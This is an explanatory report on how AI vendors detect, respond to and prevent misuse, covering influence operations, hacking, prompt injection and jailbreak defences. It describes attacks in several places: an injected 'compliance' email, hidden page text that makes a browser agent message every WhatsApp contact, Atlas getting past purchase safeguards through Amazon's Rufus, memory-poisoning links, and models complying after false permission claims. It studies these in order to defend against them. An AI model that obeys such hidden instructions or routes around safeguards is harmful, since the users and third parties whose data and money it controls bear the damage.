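The fake news network's coordination was visible on the public web. Its sites posted almost the same article about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each audience. The operator presented the sites as independent local newsrooms but had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. Anthropic used the shared hosting to trace about 70 sites to a single Claude account.

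Vendors can also search the web for text their models have written. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that OpenAI found exact matches between ChatGPT's answers and comments on X and Telegram. One prompt produced seven posts, which appeared on six X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. Matching text is a good way to find where an operation published its work, but the vendor needs to suspect an account first.

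The vendor's main advantage is that it sees the request as well as the finished post. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans while writing their prompts in Simplified Chinese. Operators promoting the Burke Institute asked ChatGPT to remove signs that a Russian speaker had written their posts, according to Avcıoğlu's *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (2026). Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, then named their employers and job titles in conversation. Someone in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts named their story-writing program "fake_news_3.py". More careful operators wouldn't make these mistakes, so the published cases probably include fewer of them.

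Other cases began with a tip. The research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI led Anthropic to one in Kenya. WhatsApp provided the lead for OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes a group in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams. In these cases, the vendor's own monitoring had missed the operation or hadn't yet recognised it.

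Outsiders could have exposed the Burke Institute too. It presented itself as an Israeli expert community and listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website came from elsewhere. The site dates from February 2025, but *OpenAI has blocked Russian network that was using ChatGPT to spread disinformation* notes that the operators didn't use ChatGPT to write its content. We therefore can't infer from the site's age when they began misusing ChatGPT.

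Investigators have traditionally used hackers' working hours to guess where they live. This works less well when AI agents do the hacking. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away.

Reused material can connect a new operation to an old one, though the link is often uncertain. OpenAI found an X account sharing images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but concluded that this didn't prove a connection. It was more confident in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which reports that OpenAI was again banning accounts from a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier, in October 2024.

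### 832 banned accounts and the attackers' own logs

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic classified each account's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives the total as 13,873 actions, about 17 per account.

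This is much broader evidence than a few case studies, but it isn't a random sample. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map their techniques, and an account that operated for months would have left more to map than one banned after two requests. The study therefore probably includes too many accounts that Anthropic was slow to catch, and it can't include any that Anthropic never caught. It is useful for learning which techniques attackers use, but it can't show how quickly Anthropic usually catches attackers.

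Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, used a different source: the prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave on a user's computer. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from attackers' machines. Some attackers were writing malware, some were expanding criminal businesses, and others were looking for software flaws.

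The safeguards did little to stop these users. Usually the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. One user gave up on a restricted model and got the same work from an uncensored one. Another model objected to helping someone who was flooding websites with traffic, but only after the tools were finished. Biasini and colleagues saw these failures across different models and platforms. They also found that beginners got limited results, while skilled users built very capable tools.

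Anthropic's account of an Iranian malware developer is more favourable than Talos's. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, though it did less well when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. Both accounts could be accurate, since they describe different people. Talos could study only attackers who had left logs it could find. Some of them were looking for flaws to earn bug bounties, so a few may have been telling the truth when they said they had permission.

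The logs are still a rare chance to see misuse that a vendor didn't select for publication. But they record the answers the attacker's machine received, so they wouldn't show whether the vendor had flagged the account or whether an investigator was already reading the conversation.

### Why these reports can't give a detection rate

The share of operations that vendors detect is unknown, because vendors disclose only some of the operations they detect and nobody knows how many took place. The seven operations in the table, which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, could be most of the serious ones or a tiny fraction.

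Even if the table's missing dates were filled in, an average based only on operations that vendors caught would make them look faster than they are. Suppose five operations start on the same day. A vendor catches three of them, after one, two and six weeks, and the other two continue unnoticed for a year. The vendor can truthfully report an average detection time of three weeks, though it caught only two of the five that quickly.

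Vendors also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Published cases may therefore leave out both ordinary scams caught within minutes and embarrassing failures. Vendors decide for themselves when they "detected" an operation and whether they acted "early", and outsiders usually can't check. Anthropic admits some failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied over many sessions without anything stopping it. That makes its accounts more believable, but readers still don't know which failures it left out.

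Outside testers could measure detection better by opening ordinary accounts and running realistic but harmless campaigns without telling the vendor's investigators. They might have the model write propaganda that they never publish, or attack computers that they own. If the vendor caught 30 out of 40 campaigns, its estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The testers would know when each campaign began, so they could also measure how long the vendor took to catch it. The results would apply only to the kinds of campaign they imitated.

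Vendors could also check their records against someone else's list of attackers. If Talos identified 200 accounts from its logs and a vendor had already banned 50 of them, the vendor's detection rate for that group would be 25%. The rate would probably be lower for attackers in general, because people careless enough to leave their logs exposed are likely to be easier to catch. Talos and the vendors would have to agree on how to match the logs to accounts, but they could start with the logs Talos already has.

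## What if the attack arrives through a web page, an email or an add-on?

Hackers and propagandists who use an AI product need an account with the vendor, even if they have to steal one. The person behind a prompt injection is a third party to the conversation, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains, so he may not have an account. The vendor has to look for evidence of him in what the agent read and what it did next.

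OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of an attack email that outside security researchers sent to OpenAI in 2025. The email looks like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it says that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees.

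### Signs of an attack nobody reports

The clearest sign of a campaign is the same text turning up in many users' sessions. If agents working for 300 unrelated customers all read that paragraph about the compliance system in one morning, one attacker probably sent it. Newsletters and invoices also put the same text in thousands of inboxes, so an investigator would look for repeated text containing instructions for an AI.

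An agent's actions can also reveal an attack if they don't fit what the user asked for. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm Zenity asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page told the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact. The agent did so, and the message invited each contact to sign up too, which could have spread the attack. Signing up for a newsletter doesn't involve messaging all your contacts, so a monitor that compared the request with the actions would have had strong evidence of an attack. The comparison is much less useful when the user has told the agent to handle the inbox however it likes, because almost any email it sends could fit that request.

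A vendor can also check where data is going. If an agent is sending an employee's address to a website that no other customer's agent has contacted, that is worth investigating. But in a sample attack that OpenAI published in July 2026, the destination was on Amazon's cloud storage, which many legitimate programs also use.

Victims seldom report these attacks because they never see the hidden text, so vendors rely heavily on researchers. Google learns of attacks from its own testers, automated attacks, paid reports from outsiders and public posts, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know about it and assign someone to fix it. In July 2026, four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI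 agent security*. A researcher's report shows that an attack is possible, but the vendor still has to search its own records to learn whether anyone has used it.

### How common are hidden instructions on the web?

Two groups have looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model judge the matches, and had people check what was left. Most of the first matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners.

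Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't give the numbers behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions meant for an AI. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,300 cases. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, which is encouraging for anyone trying to recognise repeated text. But because the search relied on stock phrases, it would mostly have found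 instructions that use them. The compliance email, at least in the part OpenAI reprinted, doesn't tell the assistant to ignore its instructions, so a search like this could easily have missed it.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing these instructions. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main article, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. This suggests that preserving page structure is an easy defence. The findings are limited evidence about targeted attacks, because most of these page owners put in little effort and neither group could search private email.

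### "Summarize with AI"

Microsoft (2026) found a real campaign in its telemetry, which includes links in the messages of its email security customers. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links that led to AI assistants and found that 31 companies had used about 50 different prompts to try to change what the assistants remembered about them.

The links often sat behind a button marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a link. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as one of the user's preferences, it may recommend the company weeks later in a different conversation.

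All 31 were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the technique to freely available tools marketed as a way to get websites cited by AI. The companies had no common operator, so this was a campaign only in the loose sense that strangers copied a method that worked, as in the March jailbreak.

An AI vendor without an email business would have had more trouble detecting this attack. The instruction arrives in the user's own message box, so the vendor's records might show unrelated customers who all appeared to have chosen to trust the same financial blog. A defence that treats web pages as untrusted but the user's messages as instructions to follow could miss the attack entirely. Vendors should record whether a person typed a prompt or a link supplied it.

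Microsoft published searches that other security teams can run to find AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted". It says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that some behaviour people had reported no longer occurs. It doesn't say how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. Blocking a link doesn't remove memories that an assistant has already saved, so Microsoft tells users to review theirs and delete any they don't recognise.

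### Add-ons with the user's own access

An add-on can do more damage than a web page, because the user has installed it and given it access. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people extend with "skills" from a store called ClawHub. A skill is a folder of code that can work directly with the user's files and network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because it can have the agent act through accounts the user has already logged in to.

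The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills in the store, 335 of them apparently from one campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates Koi's discovery to 1 February 2026. The earliest malicious skill that OpenSourceMalware dated appeared on 27 January. If it was part of the same campaign, the attack had been running for at least five days before Koi found it. SC Media reported a later count of 1,184 malicious skills.

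The store could have caught many of these malicious skills itself. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first one within minutes, and many had harmful instructions in plain text in the opening paragraph. The researchers saw no evidence that the store scanned uploads. One malicious skill reached the front page before it was removed.

An attacker who uses an add-on does have an account to ban, the one he publishes from, but the company that makes the agent may not run the store. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that ordinary browser extensions could manipulate AI agents in Chrome, Edge and three other products, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Anthropic can't remove an extension from Google's store, so it would have to ask Google to do it and protect its agent in the meantime.

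### Five responses, from fastest to slowest

Vendors have published very few response times for prompt injection, so the times below are rough estimates based on how each response works.

| Response | Likely time | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature | Minutes, if the vendor built a switch beforehand | Everything the feature did for them |
| Block a source | Minutes to hours | Anything honest from the same site, sender or publisher |
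| Require confirmation | Hours, if the product can already ask | Time and attention whenever the agent asks |
| Update a filter | Hours for a text pattern, up to days for a classifier | Some harmless pages and emails |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Little they would notice, if the training goes well |

Gavish describes much the same order at Google but gives no times. Google keeps its rules on confirmations, links and combinations of tools in one central system, where staff can change a setting or add a text pattern faster than they can retrain a model. They then generate variants of the new attack, much as Peng and colleagues did with jailbreaks, and use them to retrain filters and Gemini.

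Whether to block the source or filter the text depends on how the attack has spread. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,463 pages but only two sites, so a vendor could deal with every known copy by blocking both sites. They found another on 1,019 pages across 1,018 sites. Blocking all of those sites would take much longer and cut users off from a lot of legitimate material, so filtering for one text pattern would work better.

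Email senders are even harder to block, because an attacker can easily get a new address. A vendor responding to the compliance email might first block the address the agent sends the data to, then require confirmation before any agent submits personal details, and train a filter while these measures are in place.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Retraining is the slowest response, so it helps to start before an attack begins. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated attacker behind the resignation-letter test. OpenAI trained this attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it got the browser agent to do something harmful.

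OpenAI's attacker drafts hidden text and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker then revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. It found attack strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and it could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

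OpenAI then sent all Atlas users an update with an agent trained against these attacks. When the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same loop, and this part is rapid response in the strict sense. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say how often it has done this, how long one round takes, or how much the update reduced the attack success rate.

Zenity reported its Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested, but got past the protections, partly because the filters caught only threats written in English. The March vendor had the same problem with Portuguese. It isn't clear whether Zenity tested Atlas before or after the December update. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year.

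OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, setting its retirement for 9 August 2026 and moving its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*. The automated attacker's successor, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), trains alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for breaking a defender, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so each side has to keep improving.

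In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. For several tests of indirect injection, which arrives through a browser or a developer's tools, OpenAI says only that the model scores above 97%, so its failure rate there could be close to 3%. The model may also do worse against a person who tries different attacks, because it was trained on GPT-Red's.

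GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The machine's minimum price of 50 cents was too low to protect expensive items. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented both bad prices, however GPT-Red manipulated the agent.

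### A better filter or a less powerful agent?

A rule like that is a structural limit, which restricts what the agent can do after reading untrusted text. OpenAI's March 2026 post explains that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A structural limit restricts the sink, whereas a filter tries to remove the source. In the compliance email, the source is the message and the sink is the agent's ability to send data to a website.

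OpenAI says filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising a deceptive email is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the context to do it. ChatGPT therefore also has a safeguard called Safe Url, designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

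Suppose an attacker sends the compliance email to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, and half the agents that read it obey. Suppose also that the vendor's updated filter catches 95% of emails with the known wording but only 20% after the attacker rewrites it, and that one user in ten approves without reading when the product asks for confirmation. The one-half rate comes from OpenAI's test, and the other figures are invented.

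| Defence | Thefts with the known wording | Thefts with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Updated filter | 250 | 4,000 |
| Confirmation before sending | 500 | 500 |
| Filter and confirmation | 25 | 400 |
| No sending to unfamiliar sites | 0 | 0 |

With the known wording, the filter lets 500 emails through and half of them work. It does better than confirmation here and interrupts only the people whose legitimate emails it blocks. Once the attacker rewrites the email, most of that benefit disappears until the filter's next update. Confirmation works equally well against both versions because it doesn't depend on the wording. But people get used to clicking yes, and the more often they have to confirm, the less carefully they will read.

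Willison argued in January 2025 that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one to get through. Such a filter would still be useful against a mass mailing, and in this example it would reduce the thefts from 5,000 to 50. His argument is much stronger when an attacker wants a particular executive's files and can keep trying new wordings.

The last row of the table looks perfect, but the agent could no longer fill in a form on a new website, which is the sort of task people want agents for. Fortune reported that Atlas offered a similar choice with its logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts. An agent in that mode couldn't have sent the WhatsApp messages, and it couldn't have read anyone's email either.

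OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will deceive the worker. The Decoder has called OpenAI's broader comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. A scammer has to fool people one at a time, but wording that fools one copy of a model may fool all the others, which is a good reason to set tighter limits for agents than for staff.

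Each limit also covers only the action it was written for. A ban on sending data to unfamiliar sites wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, which went to the user's own chief executive, or the "Summarize with AI" links, which send no private data. Stopping the letter requires the user's confirmation before the agent sends an email, and stopping the links requires it before the assistant saves a memory that came from a link.

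Zenity also found that Atlas could get around OpenAI's safeguards on purchases by asking another company's agent to buy. On Amazon, Zenity's researchers got Atlas to add a delivery address and put a tablet in the basket, but the safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did.

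## When is it enough to respond, and when must an attack be prevented?

OpenAI had two ways to deal with the trick that got Amazon's shopping assistant to complete a purchase for Atlas. It could wait until somebody used the trick on real customers and then block it, or it could stop Atlas from asking other companies' agents to buy anything. Waiting would have kept Atlas more useful, but the first few customers attacked might have lost money.

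For every kind of attack, vendors have to choose between preventing it and responding once it happens. People who favour response argue that no fixed defence has held, so vendors have to be able to respond anyway, and that vendors can learn from real attacks where to spend their money. People who favour prevention reply that a response comes too late for the first victims, and that some harms can't be undone.

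Skilled testers keep getting past fixed defences. Britain's AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's within hours. Such defences may still be good enough if few of the people who want to do harm have the testers' skill or patience.

Real attacks are a good guide to spending only if the vendor sees them, and the ones it catches come disproportionately from careless attackers. Relying on them is still better than guessing, which before March might have led the vendor in the phishing example to spend its whole budget defending against forged invoices.

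A response can't protect people who were harmed before it, but a new jailbreak doesn't always harm someone immediately, because the first person to find it may be a researcher or a bored teenager. People are also harmed when an attacker gets past preventive measures.

The claim about harms that can't be undone is the strongest of the four, but it covers very different cases. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can take back a leaked medical file or the answers a distiller has already collected. Most people would still accept a small risk of those two harms in return for a useful product, though they wouldn't accept the same risk of an epidemic. A vendor therefore has to consider how large the harm is and how quickly it builds up, as well as whether it is permanent.

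### What a slow response costs

Suppose an attack does $10,000 of harm a day and would run for 90 days if nobody stopped it. The vendor blocks it after some delay, but a small part of the attack still gets through. The total loss is

L = H × [t + r × (T − t)],

where H is the harm per day, t is the number of days before the block, r is the share that gets past the block, and T is the length of the attack. In the table, r is 6% unless stated otherwise. That is close to what remained of the attack success rate when Peng and colleagues tested their best classifier on unseen variants.

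| Response | Harm before the block | Harm after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | | $900,000 |
| Block after 10 days | $100,000 | $48,000 | $148,000 |
| Block after 5 days | $50,000 | $51,000 | $101,000 |
| Perfect block after 10 days | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Even the block that is deployed after ten days and lets some attacks through prevents 84% of the harm. Responding five days sooner saves another $47,000, almost as much as making the day-ten block stop every attack. A vendor with a decent classifier and a slow release process should probably work on the release process first.

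A filter in place from the first day would have to stop about 84% of the attack to do as well as the ten-day response, and 89% to match the five-day one. That is a high standard for a filter whose designers have never seen the attack. Using both reduces the loss further. If a fixed filter stops half the attack from the start and the vendor still responds after ten days, the loss falls to $74,000. The response might be a little slower, because the vendor would have fewer successful attacks to notice.

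The block can also interrupt honest customers, and the formula leaves out the work they lose. If they lose more in a day than the $9,400 of harm the block prevents in that time, the vendor should find a narrower block.

These results depend heavily on the harm being steady. If the same attack did $800,000 of its harm in the first five days, because a popular account had shared it, and the other $100,000 over the next 85, a block after ten days would leave a loss of about $812,000. The vendor would have prevented only a tenth of the harm, despite responding as quickly as before.

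If a single answer lets someone cause a $10 billion catastrophe, then once he has it, the loss is the same whether the vendor blocks the jailbreak in ten days or ten minutes. A faster block only reduces the chance that someone gets such an answer in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a day, a ten-day response leaves an expected loss of about $100 million, and a five-day response leaves about $50 million. That is a large saving, but the remaining risk is still far too high for a product that anyone can use. The average also offers little reassurance, because a society can't spread one catastrophe over many attempts as an insurer spreads the losses from car accidents.

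### Three conditions for relying on response

Peng and colleagues say their method would work outside a benchmark only if the vendor can discover and repair a jailbreak quickly, and the harm builds up slowly enough for the repair to matter.

It is easiest for a vendor to discover jailbreaks quickly when most of the people looking for them mean well and use much the same methods as those who don't. The vendor can then learn about dangerous methods from harmless users. Peng and colleagues also suggest that minor misuse may provide an early warning, because someone who finds a new jailbreak may first test it by, for example, getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for something serious. That seems likely for jailbreaks that spread through chat groups, but a careful attacker who has found one himself has good reason to skip such a test.

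Quick repair depends on the organisation as much as on the classifier. The vendor needs agreed procedures and a way to develop, test and release an update without starting from scratch each time. Peng and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to fix than the six kinds they tested.

The last condition concerns whether an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with a jailbroken model or only a few. The vendor has time to act against someone who needs months of help with a weapon, but not against someone who needs one paragraph. The March phishing wording meets all three conditions fairly well. The thief needs victims as well as a fake page, and each page catches only some victims before a bank or browser blocks it. Response is much less effective against someone who wants one particular executive's files.

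Peng and colleagues describe the favourable case for relying on response as one in which each failure is relatively low-stakes. That condition isn't quite enough, because small harms can add up faster than anyone responds.

### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X let users edit any image posted on the network with one click, and many used the feature to sexualise photographs of real people. They didn't need a jailbreak, and like the members of the March chat group, they used the same technique without a common operator.

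The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the advocacy group that had tested OpenAI's handling of user reports, estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted on X. Its report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok posted about 4.6 million images. Researchers used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000. The tool classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling uncertainty.

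The 3 million total includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group's researchers didn't see the requests or the original photographs. They couldn't tell how many of the people had consented, or how many of the originals were already sexualised, so the total isn't a count of victims. A separate New York Times count found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two totals cover different people and periods, but both average at least 200,000 images a day.

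The sources also disagree slightly about the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December | Use of the feature takes off, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate; The Decoder dates the flood of images from 31 December |
| 2 January | Requests peak at 199,612 |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits the feature, opening it only to paying users |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users |

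The figure for the peak comes from the company Peryton Intelligence, via the Guardian and LiFO's *Tο Grok του Έλον Μασκ παρήγαγε 3 εκατ. σεξουαλικοποιημένες εικόνες*. It probably covers only certain requests. It can't include every image, because Grok averaged about 420,000 a day. The figure is still useful for timing, because it puts the peak six or seven days before the first limit.

The first limit still let anyone who paid use the feature. According to Punto Informatico's *Grok*, even the later limits didn't apply to Grok's own website and mobile app. Counting from 29 December, X took 11 days to restrict the feature and 16 to announce a rule against the main abuse.

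Difficulty detecting the images can't explain most of that delay, since they were appearing publicly on the company's own network. X expanded its restrictions after authorities in several countries had opened investigations. The Grok case is therefore a poor test of how fast a willing vendor could have responded, but it shows how little time such a vendor would have had. Even if the response had taken only 24 hours, Grok would have produced about 270,000 sexualised images by then, at the estimated average of 190 a minute.

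A block also couldn't remove what people had already posted. Punto Informatico reported that 29% of the images of children were still online on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a further investigation had found explicit material on the platform. Each image does far less harm than an epidemic, but the harm is serious for the person in it, and she can't know who has saved a copy.

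Prevention would have been unusually easy in this case, because X could have applied the rule it announced on 14 January from launch. The rule would have blocked some innocent requests, perhaps from a swimwear shop editing its own catalogue, but that seems a very reasonable trade-off.

### Two models in which waiting can pay

Economists and computer scientists studied the choice between responding to attacks and preventing them in ordinary computer security long before chatbots. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines whether a defender who only reacts can do as well as one who plans ahead.

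In their model, an attacker moves through a company's systems along routes and collects a reward at each place he reaches. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes. The more she spends on a route, the more it costs the attacker to use it, though she can never close it completely. In each round, she sets her defences, and the attacker sees them before choosing a path. She then learns which routes he used and moves some of her budget towards them. She knows nothing about the other routes or about what he wants.

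The comparison is with the best fixed defence that someone with complete knowledge of the system could have chosen. Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit against the reacting defender exceeds his average profit against that fixed defence by at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + w) / T,

where B is the budget, E is the number of routes, T is the number of attacks, and w depends on how hard the routes are to defend. With ten equally easy routes (w = 1), the limit is about 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.1% after 10,000. So a defender who learns from attacks eventually does almost as well as one who knew everything at the start. After a single attack, the limit is more than four times the budget, which guarantees nothing. In fact, the reacting defender spends nothing until the first attack has shown her a route.

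A defender who reacts to attacks can even do better than one who plans ahead but misjudges the attacker. If only one of the ten routes leads to anything valuable and the planner doesn't know which, he has to spread his budget evenly. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the whole budget were spent on that route. The reacting defender finds the right route by watching where the attacker goes. Barth and colleagues advise her to consider all past attacks, with less weight on older ones, because a defender who moves everything to the site of the latest attack will keep being caught unprepared.

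These results assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move her budget without losing much, and that she can see past attacks. After a catastrophic attack, Barth and colleagues write, "there is no 'next round'" in which to use what she learned.

An AI vendor meets the second assumption fairly well, since engineers who can retrain a classifier for phishing can also retrain it for malware. It is less clear that vendors meet the third, because they may miss many operations. The model also measures success by the attacker's profit. That measure suits fraud, because a fraudster who stops making money will probably stop, but it doesn't suit attacks by someone who wants to kill people rather than make a profit.

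In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) studied a defender who can buy protection before an attack but isn't sure what to buy. She owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 threats. Each successful attack costs her $25,000. She expects the easiest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on, but her estimates may be wrong. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round he uses the cheapest attack she hasn't blocked, as long as the attack is profitable.

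A defender with no uncertainty should buy 11 defences. If the attacker gains what she loses, he would not profit from any attack after the eleventh, which costs him $25,000. The table shows what changes as she becomes less certain, first if she must buy all her defences at the start and then if she can add them after each attack.

| Uncertainty | Defences if she buys once | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought first if she can add more | Rounds with an attack |
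|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who waits suffers more attacks but wastes less money, and the return on her security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy gives up, because she doesn't know which defences she needs. If she can respond later, the asset becomes worth defending.

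The fourth column shows that even at the highest level of uncertainty, the defender still buys three defences before anyone attacks, so uncertainty does not justify relying on response alone. Böhme and Moore also find that when defences need a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them early.

Both models omit losses to the people most likely to suffer when an AI vendor waits. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that they count only the defender's own losses, and that governments may need to act if insecurity harms others. In the phishing example, the bank's customers lose the money. A vendor could follow the model exactly and save a lot of money on filters, while other people bear the losses from the attacks it learns from.

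### How good has prevention become?

The argument for responding to attacks rather than preventing them would be weaker if vendors could build a cheap filter that stopped nearly all attackers and rarely blocked honest users. Anthropic has come closer to building one for weapons questions than many people expected.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, named after a written list of what the model may and may not help with. One classifier checks each request and another checks each answer. On real traffic, the system refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. Testers later found ways past it, mostly by disguising a request or an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier reading it alone.

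*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), published in January, describes the system's successor. The main change is that the new system judges each answer together with the request that produced it, which makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works. This required a larger classifier and increased the compute used for checking by about half.

They then reduced the compute required in two ways. First, they ran a lightweight check on all traffic and the heavier check only on what the first one flagged, which was about 10% of traffic in one version. Second, they replaced the lightweight check with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. A probe needs almost no extra compute, and it catches some attacks that a separate classifier misses.

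The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the version with one large classifier. If the 23% overhead from 2025 is a fair baseline, the new overhead would be under 1%, but this is a rough estimate because the two systems guarded different models. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. For a vendor with 100 million requests a day, that is 50,000 daily flags instead of 380,000. Some of those flags are presumably real attacks, so the system would block less than 0.05% of legitimate requests.

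Anthropic paid testers to attack these systems for over 1,700 hours. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them got the final system to answer all eight in as much detail as an unguarded model would, though they found weaker attacks on the earlier versions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts |
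|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

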